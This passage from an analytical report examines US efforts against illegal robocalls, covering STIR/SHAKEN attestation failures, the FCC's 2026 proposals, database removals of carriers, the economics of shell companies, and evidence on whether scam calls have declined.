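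Some carriers may be losing their signatures on purpose. In *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, TransNexus says it suspects carriers of sending calls over older network segments to "launder" their identity. Its main evidence was that fewer calls were arriving signed even though more carriers had permission to sign. That pattern fits deliberate evasion, but it would also appear if small carriers on old networks were handling a growing share of calls. TransNexus also sells call authentication products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

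The FCC must review the technology every three years. It later summarised its first review, in 2022, as finding that the framework was effective as designed but that its benefits depended on carriers applying the standards properly. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025) reports that before the second review, the agency asked how to judge effectiveness, including whether to measure the effect on illegal calls. Of the 13 filers who responded, eight complained about older network segments and five about improper A signatures.

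The second review came out in December 2025, and the FCC's May 2026 notice cites it as acknowledging the problem of improper attestation. The review also warned that false attestation levels can mislead the analytics software that carriers use to decide which calls to block or label as spam.

### Signatures that should not be there

The originating provider had signed the call in 65% of the ITG's traces in 2025, according to TransNexus's summary of the group's findings. In those cases, a trace could in principle have started with the signer and skipped the carriers in between. The Voice on the Net Coalition, a trade group for internet calling companies, has proposed doing this.

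That shortcut would sometimes lead to the wrong company. In about 1,000 traces, a carrier further downstream had signed the call with an A or a B. Both levels require the signer to have originated the call, so these signatures appear improper whatever the signer knew about the caller. In some other cases, the signer did not appear in the call path. A few carriers signed with revoked certificates, which the terminating provider should catch if it checks properly.

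Only about 75 traces involved a spoofed number signed with an A. About 45 involved spoofed calls signed with an A from a hacked calling platform. If these 45 were among the 75, as seems likely, break-ins account for more than half of the cases. Clearer signing rules would do little to stop these calls, because the intruder is using a system that carriers already trust.

The traces include few spoofed calls with an A, but the ITG's sample is not representative, and groups that looked specifically for impersonation found far more. The American Bankers Association told the FCC about an analysis of 12,900 illegally spoofed calls, which showed the numbers of 47 big businesses in banking, retail and healthcare. Carriers had signed over half of them with an A or a B.

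Invalid numbers provide a clearer test, because no customer can have the right to use a number that nobody has been assigned. In the first half of 2025, TNS found that some of the largest carriers had given an A to around 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, compared with 57% for other carriers. Confusion over the details of the standard cannot easily explain an A on an invalid number. Some of these carriers may have been dishonest, while others may have set their systems to sign every call with an A.

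### What an A tells the person answering

Whether an A should reassure the teacher depends on how often illegal calls get one compared with lawful calls. If *I* means that a call is illegal and *L* that it is lawful, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an A-signed call is illegal:

P(*I* | A) = P(A | *I*) P(*I*) / [P(A | *I*) P(*I*) + P(A | *L*) P(*L*)]

Seeing an A multiplies the odds that the call is illegal by P(A | *I*) / P(A | *L*). If illegal and lawful calls are equally likely to have an A, this ratio is 1 and she learns nothing from the A about whether the call is legal.

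Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 calls, or 2%, are illegal. This figure and the percentages in the first two rows of the table are invented.

| Share of illegal and lawful calls with an A | Illegal calls with an A | Lawful calls with an A | Chance that an A-signed call is illegal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% and 60% | 10 | 5,880 | 0.2% |
| 50% and 50% | 100 | 4,900 | 2.0% |
| 48% and 34% | 96 | 3,332 | 2.8% |
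| 48% and 62% | 96 | 6,076 | 1.6% |

If carriers signed carefully, as in the first row, a call signed with an A would be about a twelfth as likely to be illegal as an average call. In the second row, an A is useless for judging whether a call is illegal.

The last two rows use real data, though from different sources and years. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC in 2025 that 48% of illegal calls had an A. Since most calls are presumably lawful, the share of lawful calls with an A should be close to the share of all calls, which was 33.8% in TransNexus's data for August 2026. On those figures, an A would make a call slightly more likely to be illegal. But if Numeracle counted only calls that arrived with a signature, the fair comparison is with the roughly 62% of signed calls that had an A, and an A would make a call slightly less likely to be illegal. Either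 way, the difference is too small to affect whether the teacher trusts the caller.

TransNexus's own figures allow a more consistent comparison, though only for robocalls, many of which are legal. In August 2026, robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls, 1.6% of those with an A and 7.8% of those with a C. Compared with all calls, the odds that a call was a robocall were about half as high with an A and about 2.6 times as high with a C. Either grade is weak evidence on its own, though it is useful to software that weighs many signals.

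### Who signed matters more than the letter

TransNexus also ranks signers by the share of their signed calls that are robocalls. In September 2025, the ten highest-ranked carriers gave an A to 89.4% of the calls they signed. By August 2026, that share had fallen to 71%, and most of the other calls got a C.

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2025* (2025) reports that 93.4% of all the calls such carriers signed, including calls that were not robocalls, had an A attestation. The FCC's notice quotes the figure as the share of their robocall traffic alone. The figure still shows that carriers whose traffic is full of robocalls vouch freely for their customers.

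A terminating provider can apply Bayes' rule to each signer separately. An A from a careful carrier is good evidence that the number is genuine, but an A from a carrier that gives one to nearly every call should be given almost no weight. This may work well because illegal calls come from relatively few companies. ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. In its filing on the 2025 review, ZipDX recommended that terminating providers judge calls by the signer's record.

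This approach is weakest for new carriers, which have no record to judge. A company that loses its reputation can return under another name, and at first it may look much like hundreds of legitimate newcomers. Distrusting all new carriers would punish small businesses for being new, but trusting them would let each new shell company's signatures pass as reputable for a while.

### The FCC's proposals of May 2026

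The FCC proposed to write the three levels into its own rules and to set conditions for using them. A carrier would have to meet the FCC's due diligence requirements for customers or upstream carriers before claiming to know its customer. It would also need acceptable evidence that the customer may use the number before giving an A.

The FCC would accept evidence that the signing carrier had itself assigned the number to the customer, or a customer that is a phone company could present a delegate certificate, a credential from the carrier that assigned the number. A general promise to use only legitimate numbers, like the one Lingo accepted, would no longer be enough. The FCC also asked whether ordinary businesses should be able to use delegate certificates, which could allow the airline's call centre to get an A through a second carrier.

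The FCC would prohibit carriers from deliberately signing calls at too high or too low a level. ZipDX had given the FCC evidence that some carriers choose a lower level so that their calls attract less scrutiny. The FCC would also prohibit carriers from selling higher levels or lowering a customer's level as punishment.

Other proposals would require carriers that serve callers directly to decide the attestation level, even if they resell another company's service. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that carriers would also have to block unsigned internet calls at every point in the path. A call that lost its signature on an older segment would then need a new one to continue. The carrier adding it would usually have no relationship with the caller, so it could properly give only a C. More calls would be signed, but many of the new signatures would contain little information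 about the caller.

The FCC calls unclear criteria the primary cause of the false signatures, but a paragraph later it describes bad carriers as the main driver. Precise rules help carriers that want to comply, but dishonest carriers will sign falsely under any definition until somebody removes them. The data on invalid numbers suggest that better definitions alone would not be enough.

The FCC proposes to make STI-GA vet carriers before giving them permits, refuse those that seem unlikely to comply, and act on information even without a formal complaint. STI-GA strongly objects. Its board consists of carriers and other industry companies, so they would be deciding whether their competitors may stay in business. STI-GA cites a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court recognised that expelling a competitor from an industry cooperative can violate antitrust law. It also argues that nobody can fairly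 judge whether a company is "unlikely to comply" before it has broken a rule, and that Congress gave the FCC power over phone companies but not over STI-GA.

The antitrust concern is reasonable, but it supports changing who makes the decision. The State Attorneys General suggest adding regulators and consumer groups to the board. STI-GA would prefer the FCC to vet carriers when they enter the database. Either could work if somebody checks whether the company is real and who runs it.

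STI-GA also objects to the proposed definition of improper attestation, which would cover any attestation level that does not conform to the technical standard and "the Commission's rules". It fears that carriers would have to interpret every FCC rule each time a customer made a call. The FCC could fix this by limiting the definition to its rules on attestation.

Stricter rules could hurt some legitimate callers. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, worries that its users' calls may receive a C and that carriers will then block them or mark them as spam. Better vetting also has limits. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association for smaller and newer carriers, told the FCC in a related proceeding that bad actors already pass customer checks and that carriers also need to monitor traffic.

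The FCC also asked whether it should stop carriers from blocking A-signed calls or labelling them as spam. Such a rule would protect honest businesses from mistaken labels, but it would make a false A far more useful to a fraudster. It would be safe only if improper signing first became rare, and even then fraudsters could rent genuine numbers.

STI-GA asked the FCC to postpone the changes to STI-GA's role until the FCC has finished its rules on due diligence and the database and seen how well they work. The FCC does not appear to have adopted the attestation proposals as of early December 2026. It did vote in November to stop China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from obtaining US phone numbers directly (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*).

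## Duties on gateway carriers and removal from the network

A fraud ring abroad can usually ignore an American fine, and if it loses one phone account it can open another. The carrier that lets its calls into the US is easier for regulators to reach. That carrier often has lawful customers too, and it would lose its business if other American carriers refused its calls. Since 2022 the FCC has made carriers increasingly responsible for the traffic they accept.

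There are also far fewer carriers than callers. In its May 2026 proposal, the FCC compared the 10,872 carriers then in the Robocall Mitigation Database with 471 million retail phone connections. It believes each carrier accepts calls directly from only a small number of others. Stopping one carrier can stop every fraudster who uses it. But a carrier may lose its business over calls made by its customers' customers, so a fair rule has to consider what the carrier could have known.

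### The gateway order of 2022

The FCC cannot easily give orders to a carrier in another country, but it can tell the gateway provider what to do with that carrier's calls. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) lists the requirements that the May 2022 order placed on gateway providers.

Under the order, a gateway provider must sign any internet call that arrives unsigned and displays a US number. The signature is normally a C, but it shows the teacher's phone company which carrier brought the call into the country.

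The 24-hour deadline for answering traceback requests also first applied to gateway providers. The clock does not run on weekends, so a request received at 3 p.m. on a Friday is due by 3 p.m. on Monday. The FCC estimates that an answer takes 15 minutes of staff time, or about $11.50 at its assumed wage, so expense is a poor excuse for ignoring a request.

When the FCC notifies a gateway provider of suspected illegal traffic, as it notified RGTN in the Blue-Grace case, the provider must investigate the traffic and block any of those calls that it brought into the country. It must also block "substantially similar" traffic from then on. Without that requirement, the fraud ring could get around the block by changing the number it displays. Gateway providers must also block calls from numbers that should never place any, such as a bank's line that only receives calls.

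The duty to guard against upstream providers that send a high volume of illegal traffic applies before anyone complains. The order placed it on gateway providers, and the FCC has since extended it to every carrier. The FCC let carriers decide what steps to take, and that discretion later became the main point of dispute.

Finally, the order required gateway providers to run a programme to limit illegal robocalls and describe it in the Robocall Mitigation Database. The database opened in April 2021 for carriers that start or deliver calls, and it now covers every carrier in a call's path.

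### What carriers put in the database

In its filing, a carrier discloses its name, its owners and managers, its role in the call path, any recent enforcement action against it and whether it signs its calls. The carrier must also promise to answer traceback requests within 24 hours and attach a plan for keeping illegal calls off its network. A company officer signs the filing under penalty of perjury.

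Some of these plans have been worthless. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a set of proposals from July, cites a carrier that uploaded an unrelated tax document instead of a plan. It also says that 6,689 filings claimed full or partial adoption of STIR/SHAKEN, but only 2,143 companies were on the list of companies authorised to sign calls. Related companies sharing one authorisation may explain part of the gap, but the FCC questions whether the rules allow such sharing.

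### How the FCC cuts off a carrier

American carriers may take calls directly only from companies whose filings are listed, so removing a company's filing cuts it off without anyone touching its equipment. Other carriers have two business days to stop taking its calls, except emergency calls. The company can't file again unless two FCC bureaus agree.

For most errors in a filing, the FCC first tells the carrier what is wrong and gives it a chance to fix it. If the carrier doesn't, the FCC issues an order giving it 14 days to correct the filing or explain why it should stay in the database. The FCC removes the carrier only after these steps. For wilful violations, such as filing a plan with no relevant content, the FCC can skip the first step and give the carrier ten days instead of 14.

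A blocking order follows a separate process that starts with suspicious calls.

| Stage | Expedited removal | Blocking order |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 10 days to fix the violation or dispute it | At least 14 days to investigate the calls and report back |
| Initial finding against the carrier | None | At least 14 more days to respond |
| Final order | Removal from the database | Final determination that the carrier broke the blocking rule |
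| Deadline for other carriers to stop accepting its calls | Two business days | 30 days, for carriers immediately downstream |

Under the FCC's rules, a blocking order takes at least 58 days to have full effect. Expedited removal can take about two weeks.

The FCC has used removal from the database to get a company blocked sooner. According to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026), carriers immediately downstream of Belthrough had 30 days to block it, but the same order removed the company from the database, which gave all carriers two business days to do so. Belthrough had not answered the first notice or the initial finding. The FCC reasoned that the company had promised in its filing to cooperate with investigations, so its silence contradicted the filing. Under this reasoning, the FCC can treat almost any refusal to cooperate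 as grounds for removal.

In July 2026 the FCC proposed cutting the ten days to five, and asked whether it should remove the worst offenders without first giving them a chance to respond. Faster removal would stop more illegal calls, but it would give a carrier's lawful customers less time to find another phone company. The FCC has also allowed some removed carriers back. In March 2026 it told 35 provisionally reinstated companies to correct their filings or face removal again.

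Among foreign carriers, the FCC's rule covers only those that hand calls directly to an American carrier. If the FCC removes a foreign carrier, that carrier can try sending its calls through another one that is still listed. Whether this works depends on how closely the gateway provider watches the traffic it receives.

### More than 1,400 removals

Keith reported in November 2026 that the FCC had removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025. Two orders in August 2025 account for 1,388 of them. The first removed 185 companies, each of which had appeared in at least one traceback as the originating provider, the gateway provider or a carrier that did not respond. The second removed 1,203 companies whose filings lacked required information, about half of the 2,411 that the FCC had warned in December 2024.

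The total therefore mostly measures bad paperwork, and it doesn't show that 1,400 companies were carrying fraudulent calls. A missing plan may be a sign of a shell company, but it may also mean that a small carrier misunderstood the form or that a business had already closed.

Later orders were smaller, and several concerned specific misconduct. In April 2026 the FCC told Digital Solutions that its filing contradicted itself. Six months later the FCC ordered other carriers to block the company, which had also failed to deal with suspected illegal robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*).

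On 16 October the FCC removed Mexico IP Phone and gave other carriers two days to block it (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations*). The FCC had earlier accused the company of giving a falsified authorisation to the administrator of US phone numbers. A dishonest carrier with direct access to numbers could supply its callers with genuine ones and would have less need to spoof.

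Besides the eight companies that the FCC cut off on 13 November for ignoring traceback requests, TCPAWorld's *FCC Crackdown on Illegal Robocallers* (2026) describes 14 that were removed from the database after failing to correct their filings. All 14 had been warned, which suggests that some carriers prefer losing their registration to answering questions about it.

State attorneys general have also pursued carriers. After the first August 2025 order, 51 of them began a joint operation and wrote to 37 carriers about suspected illegal robocalls and to 99 others that accepted those carriers' traffic. In their 2023 lawsuit against Avid Telecom, the states alleged that the ITG had notified the company at least 329 times about suspected illegal calls. If so, Avid had ample warning, and the notices alone did not make it stop carrying such calls.

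### New names for old companies

The FCC says that the people behind a removed carrier can return under a new company name. One Owl Telecom, for example, shared staff, internet addresses and customers with two carriers that had already received cease-and-desist letters.

Some fraudsters may prepare for removal. The FCC is investigating whether they submit dummy filings for companies that don't yet operate, so that they can start sending calls under a new name as soon as they lose the old one. Others use stolen identities. The FCC removed a company called Chase Tech because its filing contained extensive personal details of someone with no connection to it. An investigator who relied on that filing would have pursued an innocent person.

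New carriers continue to replace old ones. At least 30 new carriers a month appeared in the ITG's traces in 2025, and the database grew to more than 11,000 filings by July 2026 despite the removals. Many of the newcomers are surely legitimate, but their numbers make a returning offender harder to spot.

Illegal traffic nevertheless appears to be concentrated. ZipDX attributed 90% of the illegal calls it examined to 45 carriers, and 80% to 25. Its sample may not represent all illegal calls, but the finding suggests that the FCC could stop many of them by acting against a few dozen companies. It would also have to track the people who run those companies, since they may reopen the same businesses under new names.

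Other carriers often have enough information to act before the FCC does. SK Teleco repeatedly appeared in tracebacks as the source of scam robocalls, and consumer advocates told the FCC that these traces kept downstream carriers informed of its role. Those carriers could have refused its calls, but they were being paid to carry them and continued to accept them. SK Teleco also failed to answer 16 traceback requests adequately, and the FCC ordered its removal in June 2026.

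### When breaking the rules pays

A simple calculation shows why removal may not deter a shell company. Suppose it makes a profit of *m* dollars a month from illegal calls and operates for *T* months before the FCC removes it. The FCC then imposes a fine of *F* with probability *q* and collects a share *c* of it. Starting again under a new name costs *E*. The owner's expected gain from each round is

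*mT* − *qcF* − *E*.

If the result is positive, breaking the rules and coming back is profitable. As an invented example, suppose the company earns $20,000 a month and lasts six months, a replacement company costs $2,000 to set up, the chance of a fine is 50%, and the FCC collects 5% of what it imposes. The first fine in the table, $10,000, is the FCC's actual base amount for putting false information in the database. The FCC has also adopted the $100 registration fee for new filings and annual renewals, but it had not taken effect by July 2026, so registering was still free.

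| Scenario | Profit before removal | Expected fine | Cost of returning | Expected gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Free registration, $10,000 fine | $120,000 | $250 | $2,000 | $117,750 |
| $100 fee, $10,000 fine | $120,000 | $250 | $2,100 | $117,650 |
| $100 fee, $1 million fine | $120,000 | $25,000 | $2,100 | $92,900 |
| $100 fee, removal after two weeks | $10,000 | $250 | $2,100 | $7,650 |
| $100 fee, $250,000 deposit at risk | $120,000 | $125,000 | $2,100 | −$7,100 |
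| $100 fee, removal after two weeks, $20,000 deposit at risk | $10,000 | $10,000 | $2,100 | −$2,100 |

The fee makes almost no difference. Multiplying the fine by 100 reduces the gain by only about a fifth, because the FCC collects so little of the fine. Faster removal reduces the gain much more, though the owner still has a small reason to return.

In the last two rows, the company must deposit money before it can register, and the FCC has a 50% chance of taking all of it. This solves the collection problem because the money has already been deposited. Fast removal also means a much smaller deposit is enough, which matters to honest small carriers because they would have to provide one too.

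The FCC has asked whether carriers should supply a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the carrier doesn't. It expects the bank's own checks to keep out some fraudsters, and a removed company would need a new letter to return under another name. The National Consumer Law Center supports a bond or similar guarantee to ensure that registered carriers are more than "hollow shell companies". One option, exempting carriers that have operated for three years, would help established businesses, but fraudsters might buy old companies to avoid the requirement.

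The calculation changes for a carrier with a lawful business to protect. Suppose it earns $500,000 a month from honest customers and has a 5% chance of losing that income for six months because it also carries illegal calls. Its expected loss is $150,000, more than the $120,000 it would make from the illegal traffic. Even a small risk of removal could deter it, as long as it believes the FCC would cut off a company with so many lawful customers.

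This is a good reason to put duties on carriers further downstream. The shell company may have nothing to lose, but the larger carrier that accepts its calls usually has something to lose. The FCC has begun to use this leverage. In April 2026 it proposed a fine against Voxbeam for carrying calls from a foreign company that was not in the database.

### Fines the FCC cannot easily collect

The FCC's written penalties look severe. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces OMB Approval and Effective Dates* (2026) covered the start of higher base fines of $10,000 for filing false information and $1,000 for failing to update a filing within ten business days. The FCC treats each violation as continuing until the carrier corrects it. In May 2026 it proposed a base fine of $2,500 per call, or $2.5 million for 1,000 calls, for carriers that fail to vet their upstream providers.

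Collecting the money is much harder. Krouse (2019), in the Wall Street Journal's *The FCC Has Fined Robocallers $208 Million. It's Collected $6,790*, reported that the FCC had collected about 0.003% of the fines it had imposed since 2015. Later settlements, such as Lingo's $1 million, should have raised that share. But Lingo was an operating phone company with a reason to settle, while a shell company may have no money left by the time the FCC fines it.

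The FCC also can't seize the money on its own. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue it in a federal court, which considers the case afresh. This procedure is central to a dispute over whether FCC fines violate the constitutional right to a jury trial.

In 2025 one federal appeals court threw out a $57 million fine against AT&T for mishandling customers' location data, because the FCC had decided the case without a jury. Two other appeals courts upheld similar fines against Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint, reasoning that a company could refuse to pay and get a jury trial when the government sued. The Supreme Court took up the dispute in January 2026. Even under the reasoning that favours the FCC, a carrier can withhold payment until the government proves its case in court.

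Under the FCC's July 2026 proposals, a fine over illegal calls would count as grounds for removal only if the carrier had paid it or a court had ordered payment. The FCC can still remove the carrier for the underlying conduct, such as ignoring traceback requests, without first winning a lawsuit, so removal is usually a more practical threat than a fine.

### Flexible duties or a fixed list

When the FCC first required carriers to know their upstream providers, it let them choose their methods. A carrier that handles a few rural exchanges faces different risks from one that buys international traffic in bulk, and fraudsters change tactics faster than the FCC can change its rules. The FCC now thinks some carriers have used this freedom to do very little. Numeracle points to a conflict of interest, since carriers earn more when they carry more calls.

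In May 2026 the FCC proposed minimum checks for carriers to make on upstream providers. A carrier would have to collect a provider's legal name, recent former names, business address, bank details, owners and managers, and any investigations in the past five years. The address could not be a post office box or virtual office. The carrier would then verify this information, review the provider's compliance with FCC rules, monitor its calls, and refuse service if the evidence showed the provider was likely to send illegal traffic.

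Carriers would make these checks before signing or renewing a contract and whenever new evidence appeared. An upstream provider could explain why it could not supply something. The rules would take effect at least a year after publication, and carriers would then have six months to review their existing providers.

The FCC would keep a general duty alongside the list and make it stricter. Carriers would have to take "affirmative, effective measures" against illegal calls even when the volume is not high. The current limit to high volumes has given carriers an easy defence, since nobody has defined how many illegal calls make a high volume. Without it, however, a large carrier could worry that a single scam call among millions would put it in breach.

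Consumer advocates want to go further. The National Consumer Law Center argued that every carrier in the path should know its traffic and block calls whose legality it can't establish. That rule would have put pressure on SK Teleco's downstream customers, regardless of SK Teleco's paperwork. But because carriers can't see whether the person being called has consented, a strict version would block many lawful calls.

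Positions within the industry differ. The American Bankers Association, whose members fraudsters impersonate, supports the proposed checks. TNS asked the FCC for clearer guidance on what would satisfy it. Verizon supported having the FCC help develop best practices, which would leave carriers more freedom than binding rules. ZipDX wants carriers to police each other because the problem is too large for the FCC alone.

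A fixed list of checks makes it harder for careless carriers to undercut careful ones, and it gives the FCC definite requirements to enforce. But fraudsters can read the list too, and a shell company could rent a real office, hire a manager with a clean record and pass every check on the first day. The monitoring duty is therefore more valuable than the initial paperwork, because a company can hide its owners more easily than thousands of complaints and traces.

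SK Teleco's case suggests a more specific rule. Downstream carriers would have to stop taking a company's calls if it appeared in repeated traces within a set period and couldn't explain them. The FCC has asked whether repeated appearances in traces should be grounds for removal, and whether to set a threshold. A fixed number would be unfair to large carriers, which will appear more often because they handle more calls. A rate based on call volume would be better, though it could still be skewed because the ITG doesn't choose its traces at random.

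The FCC is also asking whether to reconsider its 2023 decision not to hold carriers liable if they "knew or should have known" that a call was illegal. A commenter had proposed that standard, and the FCC rejected it, saying that it was unrealistic and could disrupt the market. Separately, the FCC is considering a scorecard of how well carriers deal with illegal robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*). Published scores could make it harder for a carrier to claim that it had no reason to doubt its upstream provider.

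### Blocking foreign calls that show domestic numbers

Some countries avoid part of this problem with a simpler rule. If a call arrives from abroad but displays a domestic number, the gateway provider blocks it, whichever carrier sent it. In the US, a gateway provider may accept such a call if the foreign carrier that hands it over is in the database.

The UK began with landline numbers, which rarely appear on calls from abroad for a good reason. Ofcom, the UK regulator, reported that complaints about scam calls fell by 65% at TalkTalk, one of the early adopters of the measure. The initial rule left out mobile numbers because a British customer on holiday in Spain may be calling home.

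Since October 2023, when a call from abroad shows a Finnish mobile number, Finnish carriers have had to check whether the number's owner is abroad before letting the call through. The country's regulator, Traficom, said carriers were stopping up to 200,000 scam calls a day.

India introduced a central system in October 2024. The government said carriers blocked 13.5 million calls in the first 24 hours, about 90% of incoming international calls that displayed Indian numbers.

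These results are hard to compare. TalkTalk's figure covers complaints to one company, and those may have changed for other reasons. The Finnish and Indian figures count blocked calls and do not measure how much fraud this prevented. Fraudsters can also respond by displaying a foreign number or using SIM boxes inside the country. Still, all three countries removed an easy way for fraudsters to appear local, and they did not have to identify any callers to do it.

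The rule would have stopped the calls to Blue-Grace's employees, which came through a Swiss carrier and displayed the company's own American number. It would also stop an American airline's call centre in Manila from showing the airline's number, unless the FCC made an exception. Callers would need some way to prove that they deserved an exception, which would bring back the problem of deciding whom to trust.

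The FCC's July 2026 proposal would instead stop American carriers from accepting any call from an unregistered foreign carrier, including calls that display foreign or invalid numbers. The FCC worries that fraudsters will switch to such numbers as US ones become harder to use. The proposal would close a gap that number-based blocking leaves open, but it would still depend on a database in which a company can register under somebody else's name.

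## Whether illegal calls have fallen, and why

The FCC can count the carriers it removes, and other countries can count the calls they block, but neither number shows whether people receive fewer illegal calls. Nobody can count illegal calls directly, because call records don't show whether the recipient consented or what the caller intended. Regulators and researchers use several indirect measures instead.

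| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| All robocalls | Automated calls of every kind | Whether the calls were legal, and scams by live callers |
| Suspected illegal calls | Calls that sound like fraud or unwanted selling | Whether the recipient had consented |
| Complaints | Reports to the FCC or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | People who don't bother to report a call |
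| Calls to test numbers | Unsolicited calls to lines that nobody uses | Calls aimed at a chosen victim |
| Money lost | Losses that victims report or describe in a survey | Unreported losses and, often, whether the fraud began with a call |

The number of robocalls and the losses from phone fraud can move in different directions. If fraudsters replaced a million recorded calls with a thousand well-researched live ones, robocalls would fall but losses might rise.

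### Robocalls and complaints

YouMail's *Historical Robocalls By Time* estimates the national total from the tens of millions of calls its users receive each month. Telecompetitor's *Robocalls drop month over month and year over year in January* (2026) gives YouMail's totals for 2024 and 2025. The FTC averages come from the agency's *2025 DNC Report to Congress* (2025) and *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025), and cover years ending in September. The last column adds the four legal categories that the FCC reports to Congress.

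| Year | Robocalls (billions) | Robocall complaints to the FTC per month | Complaints counted by the FCC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 30.5 | over 375,000 | – |
| 2018 | 47.8 | – | – |
| 2019 | 58.5 | – | – |
| 2020 | 45.9 | – | 212,400 |
| 2021 | 50.5 | 286,000 | 229,685 |
| 2022 | 50.4 | 154,000 | 169,465 |
| 2023 | 55.0 | 96,000 | 135,268 |
| 2024 | 52.8 | 92,000 | 159,804 |
| 2025 | 52.5 | 133,000 | – |

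Robocalls have stayed between about 50 and 55 billion a year since 2021, which is more than in 2018. The total fell to 48.7 billion in the 12 months to June 2026, which YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) describes as the lowest 12-month figure since November 2022. But monthly calls were rising again, and July's 4.35 billion were the most in a year and over 15% above the October 2025 low, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026).

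The robocall total includes pharmacy reminders and school announcements, so it is a poor guide to fraud. YouMail classed between 37% and 46% of robocalls as scams from 2018 to 2021, according to NCLC (2022). For July 2026, YouMail reported a broader category, telemarketing and suspected scams, which made up 49% of robocalls, or 2.13 billion calls. That was down slightly from nearly 2.2 billion in January, while robocalls as a whole rose by about 12%.

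Complaints have fallen much further than calls. USAFacts' *How many spam phone calls do Americans receive?* reports that the FTC received 5.78 million complaints about unwanted calls of all kinds in 2018 and 2.09 million in 2024. The FTC received roughly 148 robocall complaints for every million robocalls in 2017 and about 21 in 2024. More of the calls may now be welcome, and carriers' warning labels may lead people to ignore the unwanted ones. People may also have stopped complaining because they saw no result.

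Complaints then rose in 2025, by 26% overall and 46% for robocalls, although YouMail's total barely changed. Gephardt (2026), in *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines*, notes that the complaint figures don't show why complaints rose. The rise probably reflects more than a change in willingness to complain, because TransNexus' *FTC releases Do Not Call Registry Data Book for FY2025* points out that YouMail's estimate of scam calls also jumped in July 2025.

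The FCC's counts need more caution, since one complaint can appear in up to three categories. The older figures are also inconsistent. *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* (In Compliance Magazine) calls the 333,146 complaints of 2018 a record, but the five-year totals in the same article imply about 604,000 for 2019. The agency must have changed its method or revised its numbers.

In the FCC's figures, complaints about spoofing fell by 49% between 2021 and 2024. They kept falling in 2024, when complaints in the other three categories rose. This is consistent with callers switching from false numbers to real ones they had rented, though many recipients can't tell a false number from a rented one.

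### Calls to numbers nobody uses

Researchers at North Carolina State University avoid the problems with complaints by recording calls to honeypot phone lines. For *Who's Calling?* (Prasad, Bouma-Sims and colleagues, 2020), they monitored up to 66,606 lines over 11 months, without advertising the numbers or placing calls from them. About 9,000 of the lines had a history of abuse: spammers had used some, and earlier owners had given up others because of constant unwanted calls. On average, each line received an unsolicited call every 8.42 days, and the weekly volume neither rose nor fell.

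Prasad's dissertation, *Systems and Techniques to Characterize Robocalls* (2025), covers a longer period, from April 2019 to May 2024. Its test lines received 10.06 million calls in that time, an average of more than 160,000 a month. Prasad reports a slow decline of 127 calls per month, which would be tiny at that volume.

The dissertation's own totals imply a much larger fall, of about 52%. The lines received about 7,200 calls a day before November 2021 and 3,450 a day afterwards. The two results would roughly agree if the monthly total had fallen by 127 every day, so the dissertation may give the wrong unit. Volume varied greatly from month to month, and a straight-line trend accounts for only 23% of the variation. Changes in the set of test lines could also have affected the totals.

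Even so, this is some of the better evidence that mass calling has declined, because it doesn't depend on people complaining. It can't show how many of the calls were illegal, since some were silent and others may have been misdialled or meant for a number's previous owner.

The remaining callers adapted to signing. The share of calls to the test lines that arrived with a signature rose from about 60% in November 2021 to about 80% in May 2024. By 2024, just over half had an A-level attestation. Prasad attributes this to robocallers using genuine numbers that their carriers were willing to vouch for.

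Some callers also found ways around warning labels and honeypots. Prasad identified 362 campaigns that put messages straight into voicemail, which avoids the "Scam Likely" label that appears when a phone rings. Other callers wait for the person to speak before continuing. In early 2024, a commercial honeypot that plays recorded replies captured 2,325 callback numbers, while the university's lines, which only say "Hello", captured 247. Simple honeypots still count such calls but record less evidence about who is behind them.

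### Losses have risen

Rupy told Congress that Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, three times as much as in 2020. Reported losses from all fraud reached about $16 billion, up 25% in a year. These figures include scams that began by email or on social media, so they can't show how much of the increase came from phone calls.

State attorneys general give a narrower estimate, putting losses from scam robocalls and texts at $2 billion in 2025 (Megaw, 2026, *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls*). That figure still combines calls with texts, and a single year can't show a trend.

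Most victims probably never report their losses. A Gallup survey cited by Rupy put total losses for 2025 at about $68 billion, while the Aspen Institute's estimate of more than $3 billion a week comes to over $150 billion a year. These estimates are so far apart that even a large fall in phone fraud could be hard to see in the national total.

### The car-warranty calls

The best-known evidence that enforcement works comes from recorded calls offering extended car warranties. One operation made more than 5 billion such calls in three months of 2021. In July 2022 the FCC sent cease-and-desist letters to carriers and ordered all US carriers to act against the traffic. Rupy told Congress that the calls fell by 80% within 24 hours.

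The carriers' response to the orders probably caused the fall, since few other explanations fit such a sudden drop. The FCC didn't fine the operators until 2023, too late for the fine to have contributed.

Rupy also said that timeshare and holiday robocalls fell by 50% in 2017 after FCC enforcement, and that illegal health-insurance robocalls fell by 60% in 2019 after FTC action. Both declines came before the TRACED Act, so they are evidence for enforcement in general but not for what the present system added.

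All three figures come from sources with an interest in the result. Rupy cites the FCC's own penalty orders for the car-warranty and timeshare cases, and an FTC report on its own enforcement for health insurance. Rupy also helped to set up the ITG and represents companies on robocall matters. The figures may well be accurate, but none is compared with figures for similar campaigns that regulators left alone. The missing comparison matters more for a fall spread over a year, when a campaign might have shrunk anyway, than for a fall within a day.

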